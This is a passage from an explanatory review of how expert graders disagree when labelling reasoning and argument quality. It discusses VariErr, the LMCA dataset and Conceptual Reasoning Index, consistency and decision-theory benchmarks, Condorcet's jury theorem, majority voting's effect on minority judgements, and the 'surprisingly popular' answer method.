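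To see which view suits VariErr, the researchers modelled the chance that one grader would approve another's explanation, which was about 90% for a typical explanation. They then estimated how much this chance varied with the judge, the item, the explanation's author, and the pairing of author and judge. They argue that the graders are probably all trying to measure the same thing if items account for most of the variation, but probably have different interpretations if authors and pairings do.

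The variances were 1.16 for judges, 0.94 for items, 0.23 for pairings and 0.02 for authors. Chew and colleagues conclude that VariErr is closer to a task with several legitimate interpretations. That seems too strong, because the largest figure measures how readily each judge approves explanations in general. A judge one standard deviation stricter than average would approve about 76% of typical explanations, and one who was equally lenient would approve about 97%, though both could interpret the sentences the same way. Authors and pairings are better evidence of different interpretations, but together they account for much less variation than items do. The pairings also include judges assessing their own explanations, so some of the 0.23 may come from people favouring their own work.

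Another of their results is partly circular. Labels on ambiguous items had nine times the odds of differing from the consensus, but the researchers called an item ambiguous if graders had accepted explanations for more than one label. Such an item almost has to have at least one label that differs from the consensus.

The main obstacle is that VariErr has no true repeat gradings, which the framework needs to separate a settled interpretation from a momentary lapse. For the shared-truth model, Chew and colleagues scored each label in two ways and treated the scores as if they came from separate occasions, but this can't show what the grader would have said on another day. They describe the pairing results as evidence, not proof, of different interpretations, since two people may agree because they use the same shortcut or had the same training. The framework is probably more useful for planning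 a new study, with more graders and some repeated items, than for deciding which of VariErr's labels are wrong.

### Does sentence structure give mistakes away?

Some kinds of sentence might produce mistakes and others real differences of opinion, and logic offers a plausible way to divide them. "Some dogs bark" implies "some animals bark", but "no dogs bark" doesn't imply "no animals bark". Words such as "no", "most" and "only" change which replacements are safe, so careless readers might make mistakes with them.

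Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, tested this on 3,113 pairs with 100 labels each, using a program to sort the pairs by whether the second sentence contained such words. Pairs with such words had slightly more disagreement, but the sorting explained only 3% to 4% of the variation between pairs, and adding more features of the sentences raised this to about 5%. Choi also checked a sample by hand and found that the program's mistakes could account for most of the difference.

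Among the pairs that are also in VariErr and have more than one label, Choi found self-identified errors in 40% of those with such words and 33% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The graders' reasons also showed about the same mixture of types in both groups. Choi used a scheme with eight types of explanation, some based on the text and others on knowledge of the world, which *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) also applies. Structure therefore gave almost no help in finding mistakes here, though it might matter more in ordinary text, since all the pairs came from a collection chosen for low agreement.

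### Discussion, instructions and senior experts

Most teams use simpler remedies than a second round of blind checking. Harvey and colleagues argue that the remedy should depend on the cause. Training or feedback can help graders who don't follow the instructions, and rewriting can help if the instructions are ambiguous. If the item lacks information, as in the stroke example, neither helps, and the team has to add the information or drop the item.

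Discussion works well for slips if graders may keep their own labels afterwards, as was the case for the two experts who labelled fallacies in FAINA. It also lets people ask what a colleague meant, which VariErr's graders couldn't do. But it's seldom clear from the record of a discussion whether someone changed a label because of a good argument or because a colleague was more senior or persistent. Weber-Genzel and colleagues removed names for this reason. A team that prefers to talk could at least have everyone write down a label and a reason first.

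Clearer instructions can greatly reduce disagreement between experts. Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025), in *Multimodal RewardBench*, asked three experts to judge whether AI-written answers to questions about images were correct. With clearer instructions, the share of unanimous judgements rose from 61% to 75%. For yes-or-no judgements by three people, this means that two experts agreed on average about 83% of the time instead of 74%. Some of the earlier disagreement was therefore probably about what the question meant. The increase doesn't show that the new instructions defined "correct" well.

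A team could get the five doctors to agree on their labels by defining an "error" as any step whose conclusion could be false even if its premises were true. All five should then flag the stroke step. They would still disagree about whether giving the drug to a 78-year-old is reasonable, but the labels would no longer show that disagreement.

Changes to the task can have similar drawbacks. One of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees labelled gender stereotypes in trial transcripts, where speakers constantly interrupt one another. The graders agreed more when they labelled longer passages, but three references to a woman wanting sex then counted as one. The interviewee thought the repetition mattered because hearing a claim five times has more impact on a listener than hearing it once.

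Teams can also ask a senior expert to decide. This is quick and produces one label, and an experienced doctor may know about a trial that the graders missed. Published figures on how well this works are hard to find, and the label doesn't show whether the expert corrected a mistake or preferred one school of thought. Having two senior experts decide some of the same cases separately would help to tell these apart, especially if they came from different schools.

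It may also help if a senior expert, like the judges in *Bolitho*, says whether each label is defensible and why, instead of choosing the better one. For the stroke step, she might accept the labels of both a doctor who extrapolates from younger patients and one who wants direct evidence, but reject the label of a doctor who misread the patient's age.

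## Is it easier to agree about arguments than about conclusions?

A senior expert can judge whether a label is defensible without deciding which label is right. Similarly, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) argue in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* that experts who can't agree on the answer to a conceptual question can still largely agree on how good a particular argument about it is.

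In one example, Alice proposes utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that does the most good overall. Bob could object that this clashes with our intuitions in cases where saving several people means killing one, or that the theory runs into trouble when the amounts of good are infinite. Someone with no settled view on utilitarianism can still say that the first objection is more central and that the second is harder to argue with. These judgments also depend on what Alice has already said. If she has specified that she means only finite amounts of good, the second objection is nearly irrelevant. If she has already discussed the clash with intuition, the first objection is weak when Bob merely states it.

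The evidence offered for the thesis that philosophers agree more about arguments than about conclusions is fairly modest. Few large philosophical debates have been settled, but both sides often acknowledge the same arguments as important, and textbooks mostly teach arguments. This suggests that philosophers agree on which arguments deserve a reply, but not necessarily on how good those arguments are.

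### Rating objections

The researchers built a dataset called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) to test how well language models judge arguments. Each entry pairs a *position*, a text that states or argues for a claim, with an objection to it and at least one expert's ratings of the objection. The topics include decision theory, ethics, politics and AI safety. Both people and language models wrote the objections. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) gives the dataset's current size as 560 positions, 1,461 objections and 2,140 ratings. A grader takes about 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short pair.

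Graders give seven ratings, each from 0 to 1.

| Rating | What the grader decides |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the objection refutes those claims |
| Correctness | How much of what the objection says is true |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can pin down what it means |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing |
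| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one point |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

These ratings separate qualities that a single mark would combine. An objection can be entirely correct but useless if it only corrects a detail. It can also refute the position with one argument even if some of its other statements are false.

The grading instructions also distinguish between saying that a claim is unsupported and giving a reason to think it false. If they were applied to the stroke-drug argument, the objection "You haven't shown that age makes no difference" would get a low strength rating unless the assumption was obviously suspect. If the drug is aspirin, an objection that cited the trial in older people would be rated much higher. The two doctors who rejected the step might therefore get very different ratings for their reasons, even though they gave the same label.

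### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

One position in LMCA is an attempt to derive an "ought" from an "is", which many philosophers think is impossible. The first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and the second is that everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true. The conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. The argument is valid, and both premises look like statements of fact.

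Three people rated two similar objections to it.

| Objection | Centrality | Strength | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first premise already contains an "ought" | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.05 |
| The second premise is really a claim about what people ought to do | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.95, 1.00, 1.00 |

Either objection would defeat the argument if it were right, so both get full marks for centrality. The first objection fails because the first premise only reports a belief. A person who thinks Bertie should stay single can accept it, just as an atheist can accept that the Pope believes in God. The second objection is that the argument works only if the second premise means, among other things, that Bertie ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks he ought to, which is a moral claim.

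The first objection is wrong but plausible enough that Claude Opus 4, a leading model in 2025, rated it 0.9 overall. The model's response correctly described the premise as being about a belief, but still treated the "ought" inside that belief as a moral claim.

The graders may have been too generous to the second objection. If Aunt Dahlia had no moral beliefs, "everything she believes is true" would have no moral consequences. A defender could therefore say that the second premise is factual and that the moral content appears only when the two premises are combined. Whether that reply works is close to the question the position was about. The graders agreed, with three ratings of 1.00 for strength, but a philosopher who accepts the reply would presumably give a lower one.

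### Why strength and centrality are multiplied

Multiplying an objection's strength by its centrality gives an estimate of how much of a reader's confidence in the position the objection should remove, assuming the reader found the position compelling to begin with. In an example from the instructions, X and Y are independent, each has a 50% chance of being true, and either would make Z true, so Z has a 75% chance. Refuting X would reduce this to 50%, a fall of one third, so an objection to X has a centrality of 1/3. If the objection only halves the probability of X, its strength is 0.5 and the product is about 0.17. The chance of Z falls by that proportion, from 75% to 62.5%.

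Graders often can't tell how to divide the credit between the centrality and strength ratings. Suppose someone objects that approval voting, in which people may vote for as many candidates as they like, fails a criterion that every voting system must meet. If it does fail the criterion but the criterion doesn't matter much, two graders may agree that the objection does little damage and still rate it differently. One may take the target to be approval voting itself and give high centrality and low strength. The other may take the target to be the narrower claim that approval voting meets the criterion, and give low centrality and high strength.

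Something similar happened with a real objection, that approval voting still forces people to vote strategically. Emery Cooper gave it 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, while Lukas Finnveden gave it 0.34 and 0.94. The products are 0.34 and 0.32, and both rated it 0.35 overall. Cooper and colleagues therefore score models only on the product and don't try to settle disagreements about strength or centrality alone.

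The product can also hide disagreement. If one grader thinks an objection attacks the wrong claim and another thinks it attacks the right claim badly, they may still arrive at the same product. Similarly, people who labelled fallacies agreed more often that a passage was faulty than on what was wrong with it.

### What happened when six people compared ratings

In a closer test, four people each rated the same 52 objections to 19 positions. A fifth rated the first 43 and a sixth the first 23. They worked without seeing one another's ratings, then discussed their differences for seven to eight hours over two meetings, and also in writing. They were told to change a rating only because of a point about the argument, not just because others disagreed.

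The researchers measured how far each grader's ratings were from the group's final average, with 0 meaning identical. Half of this distance normally comes from the overall rating and half from the other ratings. The ranges run from the closest grader to the furthest.

| | All 52 objections | The 23 that everyone rated |
|---|---|---|
| First ratings | 0.081 to 0.127 | 0.064 to 0.149 |
| Final ratings | 0.058 to 0.069 | 0.044 to 0.065 |
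| GPT-5, the best model at the time | 0.169 | 0.153 |

The comparison somewhat favors the people. Each grader's final rating is part of the average, so with four graders the gap between one person's overall rating and the average of the other three is a third larger than the gap from the whole group. GPT-5 was not part of the average or the discussion. Measuring distance from Cooper's first ratings alone avoids both problems, and the people still did better, but by less. The three colleagues who had rated more than 100 of the same objections were 0.139, 0.151 and 0.159 away from her, and GPT-5 was between 0.204 and 0.211 away on the same objections.

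Some of the initial disagreement was probably inconsistency. Before the discussion, Cooper rechecked most of her ratings, and her distance from the final average fell from 0.123 to 0.077. She could also see ratings from language models at the time, but she thought rereading had helped much more.

Most large gaps between graders came from different readings of the text or different views about how detailed an objection must be to refute a position. Large gaps on correctness often came from bad estimates of what share of the claims were true, and were usually easy to resolve. After discussion, nearly all the large gaps shrank to 0.3 or less. That is still a lot on a scale from 0 to 1, although graders sometimes could find no concrete reason for gaps of this size in the middle of the scale.

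The most direct support for the thesis is a single case in which graders largely agreed on an objection's strength while holding opposite views about whether its conclusion was true. The study has no matching measure of how much the graders disagreed about conclusions in general, so it shows that they agreed fairly well about objections, but not how much more they agreed about objections than about conclusions.

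Three disagreements stayed large. In one, graders read a text in different ways and went on finding each other's readings implausible.

Another disagreement was about an intuition. The position was that poverty doesn't reduce anyone's freedom, because only active interference by other people can do that. The objection was that a person born without legs and a person whose government removes their legs at birth are in the same condition, so it seems odd to say that the first is free to walk and the second isn't. Cooper rated the objection 0.35 overall, while the other three graders gave it between 0.70 and 0.78.

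In the third case, the position was that the state should mix ethnic groups by moving households, against their will if necessary. The objection was that people have a right to choose where they live. Overall ratings ranged from 0.13 to 0.70. The graders disagreed about how far the objection was "priced in", meaning that anyone who proposes forced relocation already knows it overrides people's choices. Under the instructions, a priced-in objection should get little credit. But people can know about a drawback and still underestimate it, so it isn't obvious how little credit the objection should get.

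### Who did the grading

Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 objections, so everyone else together supplied at most a third of the ratings. A model that closely matches LMCA has therefore largely learned to match one person. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), other researchers relied entirely on a single reference rater to score models on 747 of the objections.

Four of the six graders in the test were among the researchers who proposed the thesis, and the other two were colleagues. They knew one another and worked in similar circles, which share certain examples and standards of argument. Cooper and colleagues accept that other graders might have produced different results. They found that differences in intuition caused much less disagreement than differences in interpretation, but that might not hold for a group that included, say, Catholic moral theologians and Marxist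 political philosophers. The graders tried to allow for what other people would find intuitive, but they say their own intuitions still affected the ratings.

The instructions also settle some disputed questions in advance. An objection such as "most philosophers think dualism is false" gets a strength of 0, because only arguments about the issue itself count. Philosophers who hold the conciliatory view of disagreement, described earlier with the restaurant bill, would say the opinions of well-informed people are evidence. The rule is sensible for a test of argument, but graders agree partly because they are told which side to take.

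Context doesn't always settle how strong an objection is either. One position is that using IVF to select an embryo that will become a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The objection to this position relies on *person-affecting* views, on which an act can be wrong only if it makes a particular person worse off. The selected child isn't worse off, because it wouldn't otherwise have existed. The objection seems fairly strong to readers new to it and weaker to those who know the standard replies, and the graders didn't always agree on which kind of reader to imagine.

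Some of the agreement may also come from easy cases. Models wrote many of the weak objections, while the long ones that the researchers wrote are nearly always strong. Graders didn't see who wrote each objection, but they could often guess. A model could also score well by recognising the style.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

In August 2026, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and the AI company Anthropic combined LMCA with two other tests, ACCoRD and DTBench, to form the Conceptual Reasoning Index. LMCA counts for 60% of the score and the other two count for 20% each. A model that guesses at random scores 0.

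The LMCA part uses only the overall ratings. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, describes the score as the correlation between the model's ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. Uniform harshness doesn't affect a correlation, so a model that rated every objection exactly 0.1 below the experts' average would still score 100.

Because the human ratings are noisy, Cooper and colleagues estimate, from how well the graders agreed, that even a model with the best possible judgement would score only about 85 on LMCA. They expect a ceiling at or near 100 on the other two tests, which gives about 91 for the whole index (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100). A model could in principle exceed 85 on LMCA by learning these graders' habits, but this wouldn't mean that it judged arguments better than they did.

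Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the top score in August 2026, at 73.6 plus or minus 2.1. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and the researchers loosely estimated that LMCA would start to lose its ability to distinguish the best models about a year later. The gap between GPT-5 and the graders in the 2025 study is therefore a poor guide to what current models can do.

### Testing whether beliefs are consistent

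ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains) tests whether a model's answers to related questions are consistent, which doesn't require expert opinion about the right answer. For example, the conjunction rule, which most people broke in the Linda problem, requires P(A) ≥ P(A and B). Suppose one copy of a model gives a 30% chance that an AI system will be conscious by 2050, and a separate copy gives a 40% chance that this will happen *and* most philosophers will accept it. The two figures can't both be right, whatever the truth about consciousness.

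Researchers can put each question to a fresh copy of the same model, which avoids the problem with separate groups in the Linda experiments. But a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so a single violation could be noise.

The dataset has nearly 14,000 constraints of 18 types, all written by models and covering both probabilities and preferences. The researchers checked and approved 567 of them by hand, and only these count towards the index.

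A violation shows that at least one answer has to change, but not which. Passing the test is even weaker evidence. A model that gives 70% and 60% to the two claims about consciousness satisfies the rule, and so does one that gives 2% and 1%, so the test can't favour either model even though they disagree greatly. Cooper and colleagues use inconsistency mainly as a warning, saying that if a model contradicts itself on a set of questions, people shouldn't trust its reasoning about them by default.

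Consistency may not closely track other kinds of skill either. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) reports that models often failed a different set of consistency tests, and that larger models were not always more consistent. It cautions against concluding that larger models are worse reasoners overall, because a model can become less consistent under one rule while improving in other ways.

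### Separating skill from opinion

DTBench (Decision Theory Benchmark) covers situations in which someone can predict a model's behaviour accurately, as in Newcomb's problem, or in which the model deals with near copies of itself. The test has 407 multiple-choice capability questions, which have correct answers, and 130 attitude questions, which record what a model favours. Only the capability questions count towards the index.

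Under this division, "how much do people who take one box in Newcomb's problem win on average?" would be a capability question, and "should you take one box?" would be an attitude question. Philosophers in both camps should give the same answer to the first. Favouring one box therefore doesn't affect a model's capability score, provided that the researchers have sorted the questions correctly. Caspar Oesterheld, who has published on decision theory, wrote most of the questions, and Cooper checked all of them independently, but two experts who work together could still overlook an assumption they share.

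Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of DTBench's capability questions correctly, so the benchmark can no longer distinguish much between the leading models. The result also suggests that models' remaining weakness on conceptual questions, at least as the index measures it, is mostly in judging arguments and staying consistent.

### Showing the choices behind an answer

LMCA grades objections that somebody has already thought of. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) deals with the choices that lead to an answer, including ones the reader might never notice. It starts from multiverse analysis, a practice in statistics. Analysts who study the same data can reach different results because they make different defensible choices, such as which outliers to exclude, so a multiverse analysis varies those choices and reports how the result changes.

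Their system does something similar for open-ended questions. An ordinary chatbot asked whether we should fear death may answer the easier question of whether fearing death is useful, without saying that it has switched questions. The system first asks the user how to approach the question, for instance by analysing the concepts of fear and death or by starting from what it is like to face dying. Each choice leads to further ones, such as whether death is total annihilation, and eventually to an answer. The user can go back, choose differently and see where the paths diverge. A philosophical question produces about 60 decisions and 140 answers on average.

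A language model checks this structure for six problems. The first five are steps that could lead to more than one result, steps that do more than the option shown to the user describes, options that duplicate one another, options that contradict an earlier choice, and questions that don't follow from the path so far. The sixth check is for *completeness*, where the model tries to generate a reasonable option that is missing. The system then rewrites whatever failed.

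Ye and colleagues based the standards for these checks on repeated conversations with a philosophy professor, an AI alignment researcher and a poet, whose intuitions they turned into written principles and worked examples. The checks matched the experts' verdicts on 91% of the test cases that had been set aside. But each field had only one expert, and another philosopher might have wanted different questions or rejected some of the steps. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also wrote, checked and repaired the structures, so it could miss an option when checking for the same reason it left that option out at first. Ye and colleagues say that the checks don't certify the result.

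Users in a 15-person study reported that the system helped them see the decisions behind an answer and explore alternatives. Their reports don't show whether they reached better answers.

For the stroke drug, a system of this kind might stop at the inference to an older patient and prompt the user to choose whether to assume that age makes no difference. The five doctors could then see which assumption divided them, but they would still have to decide whether to make it.

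### From good arguments to true conclusions

Refuting an argument doesn't refute its conclusion. If the second objection to the argument about Aunt Dahlia succeeds, one attempt to derive an "ought" from an "is" has failed, but somebody may find a better one. Similarly, a position that survives every objection in the dataset may still be wrong, because the best objection may be one nobody has thought of yet.

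Agreement about individual arguments may also leave the main dispute unresolved. Two philosophers could rate every known argument about utilitarianism identically and still disagree about the theory, because each has to weigh, for example, a strong appeal to intuition against the theory's simplicity. LMCA has no rating for how they weigh such considerations.

Cooper and colleagues also claim that evaluating arguments helps people make progress towards conclusions. Their evidence is that people usually construct and consider arguments when they try to reach philosophical conclusions, but this doesn't show that the arguments improve the conclusions. Several groups have tested whether arguments help people on questions with known answers by having AI systems debate in front of a judge. Conceptual questions have no answer key, so anyone who relies on those experiments has to assume that what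 works for checkable questions also works for philosophy.

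## Does majority voting erase valid minority judgements?

When graders disagree, most teams let the majority decide. Voting is cheap, and there has been a mathematical argument for it since 1785.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The argument for majority voting comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician. Suppose three graders independently judge whether a step is valid, and each is right 60% of the time. All three are right 21.6% of the time (0.6³) and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time (3 × 0.6² × 0.4), so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With five graders this rises to 68.3%, and it approaches 100% as the panel grows. But if each grader is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, and larger panels do worse.

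Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that there is one correct answer, that the graders' errors are independent, and that each grader does better than chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains why independence rarely holds, even if the graders never speak to each other. Doctors who have all read the same misleading trial will tend to make the same mistake, and polling more such doctors won't correct it. In a more realistic version of the theorem, bigger groups still do better, but even a huge group is right only about as often as its members' shared evidence points to the correct answer.

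Experts can also do worse than chance on some kinds of items. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked art professionals, mostly gallery managers, to estimate the prices of 90 twentieth-century artworks. The average professional had a 30% chance of pricing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but the majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Expensive works are rare, so each professional leaned towards a low price, and taking a majority vote counted that same assumption once for each person who shared it.

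### Two schools on one panel

Assuming one correct answer makes sense for some kinds of reasoning. When logicians vote on whether an argument is valid, logic determines who is right. It is less clear that anything determines how far a doctor may extrapolate from a trial in younger patients.

Suppose 60% of experts belong to a school that accepts such a step and 40% to a school that rejects it. Both schools can defend their standards, and no expert makes a mistake in applying them. If a team picks its panels at random, the arithmetic is the same as in Condorcet's jury theorem, but the 60% is the size of a school rather than the accuracy of a grader.

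| Panel size | Larger school wins | Smaller school wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 31.7% |
| 11 | 75.3% | 24.7% |
| 25 | 84.6% | 15.4% |
| 101 | about 98% | about 2% |

With small panels, the gold labels contradict one another. About a third of items of this kind get the smaller school's verdict and the rest get the larger school's, depending only on who graded them. If the team had hired only three of the five doctors who judged the stroke step, three of the ten possible panels would have called it an error. Larger panels make the labels more consistent, but only by removing the smaller school's view. Anyone who saw only the labels could easily mistake this for greater accuracy.

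Newcomb's problem is a real example of expert disagreement. Of the philosophers in the 2020 PhilPapers survey who favoured taking either one box or two, about 44% favoured one. A random panel of three such philosophers would have a one-box majority about 41% of the time, so its verdict would mostly reflect who was on it.

Very small schools of thought have almost no chance of winning a majority vote. If a team drew panels of five at random from 1,000 surgeons, the 11 spinal specialists in *De Freitas v O'Brien* would have a majority on about one panel in 100,000.

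Voting can even discard a judgement that every grader shares. Suppose three graders check an argument with three steps, and each finds a different step faulty. Every step passes by two votes to one, so a team that votes step by step will record the argument as sound, although all three graders think it is faulty. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. A vote on the whole argument would preserve the graders' shared judgement, but it wouldn't show which steps they thought were faulty.

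### Does disagreement disappear with more graders?

If disagreement came only from slips, a large enough group of graders should cluster around one answer. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested this on natural language inference, the sentence-pair task from VariErr. They asked 50 people per pair to move a slider to show how likely the second sentence was to be true, given the first. Removing unusable ratings left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

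"Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences" (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) analysed people's ratings of how likely one sentence is to be true given another. It assumed that ratings should scatter around the true answer in a single bell curve if people differed only through careless mistakes. For each sentence pair, the study fitted one bell curve and also a mixture of several, then checked which better predicted ten held-back ratings. In 20% of pairs, the mixture had a second cluster with more than a fifth of the weight. One of these pairs depended on whether swatting something necessarily means hitting it hard. Most pairs had only one cluster, so a single label would have summarised them fairly well.

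People disagreed more when they were given more context. The variance of their ratings was 0.34 when they compared single words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 when they read a whole paragraph first. For example, people generally agreed that "boating" may or may not involve picnicking, but split into two groups after reading about boating on a particular canal. In HealthBench, by contrast, physicians disagreed more when a conversation lacked context. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call their finding preliminary, partly because long texts are more tiring to judge.

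*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) collected 100 labels per item. Its dataset, ChaosNLI, includes 3,113 pairs on which only three of the five original graders had agreed. The new majority differed from the old one on 25% of the pairs from one source and 32% of those from another.

| First sentence | Second sentence | Original five | New hundred |
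|---|---|---|---|
| A woman sits on a bench wearing headphones | She is listening to music | 3 entailment, 2 neutral | 7 entailment, 93 neutral |
| A person glides with a huge parachute at sunrise | The person is falling to safety with it | 3 entailment, 2 neutral | 50 entailment, 50 neutral |

In the first example, the two outvoted graders held what proved to be the usual view. In the second, there is no majority. To check whether such splits were stable, the researchers asked another 100 people about a sample of the pairs. The two groups divided in similar proportions, but their majority labels differed on 14% of the sampled pairs from one of the two sources. When opinion is nearly even, the majority label can largely depend on chance, even with 100 people voting.

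These figures exaggerate the problem for ordinary items, because Nie and colleagues chose pairs with low agreement. The changed labels make up only about 4% and 5% of the full test sets they came from. The graders were also crowd workers who typically spent 10 to 13 seconds on a pair. Above all, a stable disagreement isn't necessarily defensible. Most students got the Linda problem wrong, for example, and another class would probably have done about the same.

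### Whose judgements lose the vote?

Most of the evidence that voting erases the views of particular groups concerns offensive language and similar social judgements. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) compares individual graders with the majority on eight yes-or-no tasks about hate speech, sentiment and emotion. On the disgust task, 27 of the 82 graders had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority label, even though their own votes counted towards it. About a third of the 1,481 graders in the sentiment data also agreed poorly with the majority. Some of these kappas may be low only because one answer was much more common than the other.

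The sentiment data also recorded the graders' race, gender and politics. White graders had an average kappa of 0.42 with the majority, and Black graders 0.37. The difference is statistically significant but small compared with the spread within each group (standard deviation about 0.26), so race was a poor guide to whether a grader in this dataset would be outvoted. Differences by gender and politics were not significant.

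Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied HateXplain, a collection of about 20,000 posts. Three people labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. The labellers disagreed on 950 posts in the test set. On 405 of these (42.6%), they differed only over whether the post was hateful or offensive. On the other 57.4%, at least one labeller called the post normal.

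The graders had also highlighted the words that justified their labels, and these highlights suggest why they disagreed about whether posts were hateful or offensive. When two graders chose different labels, the words they had both highlighted made up on average 59% of the words either had highlighted. For pairs who chose the same label, the figure was 57%. Graders who disagreed therefore seem to have noticed the same words but judged them differently. Still, Muhumuza and colleagues accept that with only three graders per post, a two-to-one split could be one person's mistake.

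They also trained a language model on the majority labels. It matched the majority on 80% of undisputed posts but only 58% of disputed ones. When it was wrong at the hateful/offensive boundary, its average confidence was still 71%. Training on soft labels barely changed its accuracy. However, they measured accuracy against the majority label throughout, so correctly predicting the minority's view would have counted as an error.

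*Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard, 2024) examines which kinds of judgement get outvoted. In one of its two datasets, three graders sorted sexist posts into 11 types. Five of these were hard to recognise and often more harmful, such as backhanded compliments and support for mistreating a particular woman. These five types made up 11% of the labels when the majority decided, 12% when an expert decided, and 26% when the researchers took the label that the fewest graders had chosen. Careless choices account for some of that increase, because they scatter across all the types and so often land on rare ones.

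Many of the disagreements in this dataset arose because a post fitted several types but graders could choose only one. This limit excluded valid judgements before the majority vote. Letting graders choose more than one type would have kept them.

### Does this carry over to expert reasoning?

The arithmetic of the two schools applies to any subject, because it depends only on how many people hold each view. The findings about offensive language apply less well to reasoning errors. Someone in the group a post insults may know things about its effect that other graders don't, so their sincere reaction is evidence about whether the post is offensive, whereas a grader's sincere feeling that a conclusion follows is much weaker evidence that it does.

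The nearest equivalent in expert work is probably specialist knowledge, as when doctors who haven't read a trial outvote those who have. Training can also create schools of thought with different standards, as it might have among the Lojban experts and the oncologists described earlier.

But schools of thought don't always match obvious groupings such as medical specialty. Specialty didn't explain the disagreement in HealthBench, so a team that hired one physician from each specialty might wrongly think it had covered the range of opinion. A team has to know which differences between graders matter before it can balance a panel or use a method such as jury learning, which lets it choose whose judgements a model follows. Few figures exist on how often a vote among experts discards a defensible judgement about reasoning, so the size of the problem there is uncertain.

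### Many dissenters are simply wrong

Defenders of voting can reply that most minority labels on clear questions are mistakes. Suppose an item has one correct answer and three graders are each right with probability p, independently of one another. The chance that exactly one grader dissents and is wrong is 3p²(1 − p), and the chance that exactly one dissents and is right is 3p(1 − p)². Dividing the first by their sum gives the share of lone dissenters who are wrong, which is p. If graders are right 90% of the time, nine in ten lone dissenters are wrong, and a team that kept every lone dissent would mostly be keeping errors.

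In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) accepts that a majority label makes sense when people largely agree, as on whether "learn" is a verb. She objects to using one when several answers may be plausible, as on whether a comment is toxic. She also lists separating errors from real variation as an unsolved problem.

The available estimates suggest that valid minority judgements and errors are both common. Pandya and colleagues had an expert check 100 disagreements from each of their two datasets, and the expert judged 69% and 76% to be valid differences of opinion and the rest to be noise. The test was fairly lenient, since a minority label passed if someone could explain and justify it. In the sentence-pair study described earlier, graders checked their own work, and about 15% of the distinct labels turned out to be errors.

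Always siding with the minority doesn't solve the problem either. In the second sexism dataset, doing so raised the share of posts labelled sexist from 31% to 34%. Two models trained on the minority labels classified 43% and 49% of posts as sexist.

### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec and colleagues proposed a method that can select a correct minority answer without assuming that minorities are always right. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give it. The method then picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

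Suppose 100 doctors judge the claim that aspirin should prevent strokes in a healthy 78-year-old. Sixty accept it, and forty reject it because they have read the large trial in older people. The sixty see no reason for anyone to disagree and predict that 90% will accept the claim. The forty know that many colleagues haven't read the trial and predict 70%. On average, the doctors predict that 82% will accept the claim (0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 70), but only 60% do. Rejecting it is therefore the surprisingly popular answer, with 40% support against a predicted 18%.

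The method relies on informed people predicting that others will be wrong. When the researchers asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people wrongly said yes and expected nearly everyone to agree. Those who said no, probably because they knew the capital is Harrisburg, expected to be outnumbered. Giving more weight to confident answers didn't help, because both sides were about equally confident.

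Across 490 yes-or-no questions, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. It made 48% fewer on state capitals and 14% fewer on general knowledge. It also did better than voting when 25 dermatologists judged from photographs whether skin lesions were malignant; biopsies had already established the correct diagnoses. With the art professionals, it in effect lowered the share of votes needed to choose a high price from 50% to about 25%, which removed the panel's bias towards low prices.

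The method can fail if the informed minority doesn't realise it is a minority. Suppose the forty doctors assume that everyone has read the trial and predict that only 10% will accept the claim. The average prediction falls to 58% (0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 10). This is below the actual 60%, so acceptance becomes the surprisingly popular answer, although nobody has changed their vote. Graders can also cheat by predicting low support for the answer they want to win, though Prelec and colleagues describe a payment scheme that discourages this. Small panels are another difficulty. Most panels in these studies had between 20 and 51 people, far more than the three or five who usually grade an item.

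Prelec and colleagues suggest using the method for legal and historical disputes, where nobody can check the answer, but their proof that it works assumes that one answer is correct, or at least best supported by the evidence. Suppose 44% of a panel of philosophers favoured one box in Newcomb's problem, and the panel had predicted that 35% would. The method would select one box, but this result would show only that the philosophers had underestimated the number of one-boxers.

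## How can a model represent graders who disagree?

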